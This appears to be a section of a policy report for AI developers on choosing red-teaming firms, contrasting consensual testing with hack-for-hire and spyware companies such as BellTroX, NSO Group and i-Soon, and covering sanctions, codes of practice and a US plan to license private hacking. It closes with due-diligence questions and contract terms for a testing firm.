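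### BellTroX and its unnamed clients

In 2017 a journalist asked Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, to investigate phishing emails. The attackers had disguised their links with a web-address shortener that numbered its addresses in sequence. The researchers worked through the sequences on this and related shorteners and collected almost 28,000 links, many of which contained a target's email address. Citizen Lab's *Dark Basin* (2020) attributes the campaign with high confidence to people at BellTroX InfoTech Services.

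The targets were often on the same side of a lawsuit, a business deal or a political dispute. They included American groups campaigning over what ExxonMobil knew about climate change, investors betting against the German payments company Wirecard, and people who seemed to be going through a divorce. None of them had agreed to a security test. Citizen Lab couldn't establish who paid the hackers, but thought someone had probably briefed them in detail because their emails imitated the targets' colleagues so accurately. A US court later convicted one middleman, Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator who had hired hackers in India to attack climate campaigners and critics of Wirecard, and in 2023 sentenced him to 80 months in prison. Clients had paid him more than $4.8 million over about five years.

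BellTroX's staff advertised "Ethical Hacking", a term from legitimate security testing, although some also listed "Corporate Espionage" among their activities on LinkedIn. The company and its employees had hundreds of endorsements there from people in private investigation and corporate intelligence, many of them former police officers, soldiers or FBI staff. Citizen Lab cautions that an endorsement may be innocent. In 2022 Google's threat analysts linked former employees of BellTroX and of Appin, an older Indian security company, to a new firm that openly advertised corporate espionage.

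BellTroX mostly sent people to fake login pages, which did not require an intelligence agency's tools. It left the source code for those pages openly available online, but still got into at least one campaigner's email because the hackers reused a stolen internal message as bait. A basic background check would have shown that US prosecutors had indicted the company's director, Sumit Gupta, in 2015 over a similar scheme.

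### NSO Group and the WhatsApp lawsuit

NSO sells Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without the owner tapping anything. The company says its customers are government agencies, and Israel's defence ministry licenses its exports. Many of its staff came from Israeli military intelligence, a background much like that of the private red teams that AI developers hire. NSO also has the exploits that those teams often lack, and it admitted in court to spending tens of millions of dollars a year on ways to install its spyware.

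The people whose phones Pegasus infects don't consent, whether or not the customer has a warrant. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* that the spyware was used at least 226 times against staff of the news outlet El Faro in about seventeen months. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found that the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement, was hacked with Pegasus that year.

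NSO has long said that only its customers can see what Pegasus collects. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports Tusk's allegation on 2 December 2026 that the company "had full access" to information the previous Polish government gathered with the spyware. Tusk was one of the people under surveillance and was attacking political opponents, so his allegation needs independent support. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show that the company runs the systems that deliver the spyware and relay its data, and monitors customers' systems. This is stronger evidence of close involvement, but it doesn't prove that NSO's staff read the stolen messages.

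WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users, alleging violations of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a similar Californian law and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO argued that its government customers gave it immunity, but an appeals court rejected that in 2021. In late 2024 the trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, ruled for WhatsApp, and a jury then awarded $167 million in punitive damages. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that Hamilton found that sum excessive. The final judgment was $4,447,190 (*Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, Mealey's, 2025), or about $3,200 for each targeted user.

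Hamilton also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. The order probably worries NSO more than the damages, since the company had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In December 2025 she refused to suspend the order during NSO's appeal. NSO is appealing liability, damages and the order, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), which describes a brief the institute filed in May 2026.

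In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, saying it had found 23 new accounts with signs of NSO testing. She refused on 16 October, finding that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding detail (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had feared that explaining how it recognised the accounts would help spyware makers avoid detection. An AI developer that suspected a former testing firm of probing its systems without permission could also have to choose between revealing its detection methods and weakening its case. In September another California judge dismissed the El Faro journalists' suit because they had not shown that it belonged in a court there.

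### i-Soon and the Chinese state

In February 2024 someone posted to GitHub hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese security company formally called Anxun Information Technology. The files included contracts, product brochures and staff chats in which employees complained about low pay. The chief executive, Wu Haibo, had belonged to the Green Army, a group of Chinese hobbyist hackers in the 1990s. The staff's careers are less well documented, but i-Soon seems to have relied on hackers from the private sector rather than former intelligence officers.

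i-Soon's main customers were Chinese government agencies. The Justice Department said in March 2025 that the company's hackers had worked at the direction of China's police ministry and its civilian intelligence service. i-Soon's leaked files mostly showed attacks on foreign governments, such as those of India, Taiwan and Mongolia. Fortune (2025) notes that the US indictment also listed as targets Chinese dissidents, religious organisations and media outlets in the United States, along with the Defense Intelligence Agency and a research university. According to the indictment, the company charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

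The hackers also chose some targets themselves and tried to sell what they stole, according to the Associated Press (2025). Such a firm could therefore attack an AI developer without a client and look for a buyer afterwards. It might also get government help with exploits. Leaked chats suggest that Chinese police passed software flaws from a hacking contest to contractors, which would fit China's rules on reporting them.

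Bloomberg Law's *US Says China Paid Hackers to Target Critics, Steal Data* (2025) reports that prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officials over hacking between 2016 and 2023, and allege that paying the company helped the Chinese government hide its involvement. *DoJ Busts Alleged Global Hacking-for-Hire Network* (Jackson, 2025) reports that all the defendants were still at large, so no court had tested the charges. But the leaked files, which came from a different source, support the main allegation that i-Soon hacked for the state.

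### How a red team differs

| | Private red team | BellTroX | NSO Group | i-Soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's consent | Written permission | None | None, though the customer may have a warrant | None |
| Client | Normally the organisation under attack | Hidden, sometimes behind a private investigator | Governments, which NSO rarely names | Chinese agencies, or no one until a sale |
| Source of exploits | Mostly known flaws, plus the team's own research | Mostly fake login pages instead of exploits | Mainly its own research | Its own tools and probably some flaws from the state |
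| Use of stolen data | Proof of access, then deletion | Probably goes to clients, and some may have reached the press | Goes to the customer, with NSO's own access in dispute | Goes to the state or up for sale |
| Report to the target | A full account and advice on repairs | None | None | None |

The target's consent is a much better way to distinguish red teams from hack-for-hire firms and intrusion vendors than the source of their exploits. Most of the other differences follow from consent. A firm that works for the organisation it attacks has someone to report to and no obvious buyer for the data. The source of exploits is a poor test because BellTroX, a hack-for-hire firm, used simpler methods than many red teams, and a very good red team would do research like NSO's.

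The law also uses consent to distinguish testing from hacking by private companies. A tester and a BellTroX employee could send the same fake login page to the same person, but only the tester would have permission from whoever controls the account. NSO's case shows that a government customer's approval doesn't count as permission from WhatsApp.

Testers can't always tell whether the client has agreed to the test. The criminal group FIN7 set up a fake security company called Bastion Secure and advertised for staff. In 2021, researchers at the security firm Recorded Future reported that the company gave one recruit access to a supposed client's network and instructions to find its administrators and backups, but no proof that the client had agreed. Attackers want this information before they deploy ransomware. Honest testers therefore have their own reasons to insist on seeing the client's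 signature.

Some experienced operators knowingly break the law. Three former members of US intelligence or the US military worked for an American contractor in the United Arab Emirates, then moved to a local company and built hacking systems for the Emirati government without the required US licence. In 2021 they agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. Congress tightened the limits on work after government service in 2022.

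The same investor can own both a company that sells intrusion tools and one that sells defenses against them. From 2016 to 2019, the American investment firm Francisco Partners held a majority stake in the spyware vendor NSO and a large stake in the firewall maker SonicWall. Nothing public suggests that the two companies shared information, but a SonicWall customer who looked only at its products would not have learned about the connection.

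### Cobalt Strike in criminal hands

Criminals value Cobalt Strike for the same reasons red teams do, and the Russian intelligence officers behind the SolarWinds operation also used it. Many criminals run cracked copies, which work without a licence. In 2023, Microsoft said it had linked such copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

Fortra, which now owns Cobalt Strike, vets its buyers, but vetting only helps if the buyer is the real user. Leaked chats from the Conti ransomware gang describe a plan to spend $60,000 to get a genuine licence, with about half paying a legitimate company to act as the buyer. In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group got a US court order that let them take down servers running cracked copies. In June 2024, police led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to hosting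 companies, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80 percent in two years. Some criminals probably switched to other testing tools, several of which are free.

A developer's defenders who find Cobalt Strike during a red-team exercise can't tell from the program alone whether it belongs to the testers. A real intruder could go unnoticed because the trusted agents assume the activity is part of the test. The testing firm should give the trusted agents a daily list of its servers and file fingerprints so they can investigate anything not on it.

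### Codes of practice, trade listings and sanctions

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools. It brings together governments, companies and civil-society groups. In April 2025 more than twenty states endorsed a voluntary code of practice under which they would control exports, supervise their own use of such tools and consider suppliers' conduct before buying. Israel, where NSO is based, was not among the first to endorse the code. The organisers then began work on guidance for the industry.

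The code covers what states buy and license, so it barely applies to a firm like BellTroX, whose clients were apparently private. It doesn't try to ban hacking tools outright, since the same software has legitimate uses, including red-teaming. Guidance for companies could be more useful to an AI developer, which could write it into a contract with a red-teaming firm and ask for evidence that the firm complies.

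The United States has used stronger measures. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, so anyone sending NSO goods or software covered by US export rules needs a licence. In June, WhatsApp (2026) still described NSO as blacklisted. The department listed Positive Technologies, a Russian company that sells penetration tests, at the same time as NSO. The US Treasury had sanctioned Positive Technologies months earlier, alleging that it supported Russian intelligence and that its conferences served as recruiting events for the spy agencies. Of these cases, this is probably the closest to what a developer should worry about, because real testing customers had been dealing with a company that, according to the Treasury, also helped a foreign intelligence service.

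BellTroX has gone years without such a listing. On 9 September 2026, more than six years after *Dark Basin*, a bipartisan group of US lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to list it and two other Indian firms, according to Citizen Lab's *Group of Bipartisan Lawmakers Ask US Government to Ban Several Hack-for-Hire Firms* (2026). A developer should therefore check these lists but shouldn't treat a firm's absence from them as evidence that it has done nothing wrong. A listing would also do less harm to a company that needs little more than email accounts and rented servers than to NSO, which depends on investors and large contracts.

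### The US plan to let companies hack criminals

While penalising some hacking companies, the US government was considering how to use others. In 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed letting the president issue letters of marque to people who would go after foreign online scammers. These licences once allowed private ships to attack an enemy. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that in its March 2026 cyber strategy, the administration promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversaries' networks.

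The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, sets up a programme that would let vetted American companies spy on foreign criminal groups' systems "without authorization from the owner" and disrupt them. An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must both review every operation and approve it in writing. The departments can require each company to put up at least $1 million, which it would lose if it broke its contract. A company that strays onto an American's system must stop and report it at once.

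Under the memorandum, government control replaces the system owner's consent as the legal basis for an intrusion, so the same act would be lawful inside the programme and a crime if the company did it alone. The memorandum also presumes that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. That presumption could be risky, since i-Soon both sold to ministries and hacked on its own account. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about escalation and about blaming the wrong attacker.

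*The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the effort succeeds. Officials had 60 days to write the operating procedures. Days after that deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that payment and protections for companies were still unresolved.

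If the programme goes ahead, an American firm could test an AI developer while also hacking foreign criminals for the government. The criminals might retaliate against the firm and find the reports it wrote for clients. The firm would also have a commercial reason to reuse what it learned from clients, because the memorandum lets companies collect threat information under private agreements and use it to propose operations. Companies must disclose those agreements to the government. An ordinary red-team contract seems to fall outside that duty, but if the developer also agreed to share threat information, the firm might have to disclose that agreement. The developer's contract should forbid the firm to use anything from the test in an operation without the developer's written consent.

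### Questions for a testing firm

The most revealing question about other clients is whether the firm, or any company with the same owners, has broken into systems without permission from whoever controlled them, including for governments. A firm that has done this lawfully for a government may have the experience the developer wants, but that government might also value the developer's secrets. The developer should also ask about work for rival AI companies, exploit brokers, and private investigators or law firms seeking information about an opponent.

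The developer needs the names of the people who ultimately control the firm, its large investors and lenders, and the other security or surveillance companies they own. Any of these can change during a contract. NSO, for example, changed hands in 2014, 2019 and 2025. The contract should therefore require notice before a sale and let the developer end the work and have its data deleted.

The firm should explain where it gets its exploits and whether any seller has sold the same flaw to someone else. Buying from a broker funds a market that also supplies spies, and one broker, Operation Zero, bought the exploits that Peter Williams stole from Trenchant. A purchase contract may also forbid the buyer to tell the software's maker about a flaw, because sellers often receive part of their payment only while it stays unfixed. The testers could then break into the developer's network through a flaw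 that they aren't allowed to help anyone fix.

The contract should give the developer ownership of any zero-day the testers find, require a prompt report to the software's maker, and forbid the firm to sell the flaw or keep it for other jobs. If the developer pays $600,000 for the test and the team finds a flaw in a widely used program that would sell for $1 million, the firm could earn more by selling the flaw than from the whole contract, and the developer would stay exposed to whoever bought it.

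A dishonest firm can lie about all of this, so the developer should check what it can. In an afternoon, it can search court records and US trade and sanctions lists for the company, its directors and their earlier businesses. In BellTroX's case, this search would have turned up the 2015 indictment. The client list is harder to check because an honest firm owes its other clients confidentiality. An outside auditor could read the list and the exploit purchase records under a secrecy agreement, and tell the developer only whether they include anything the contract prohibits.
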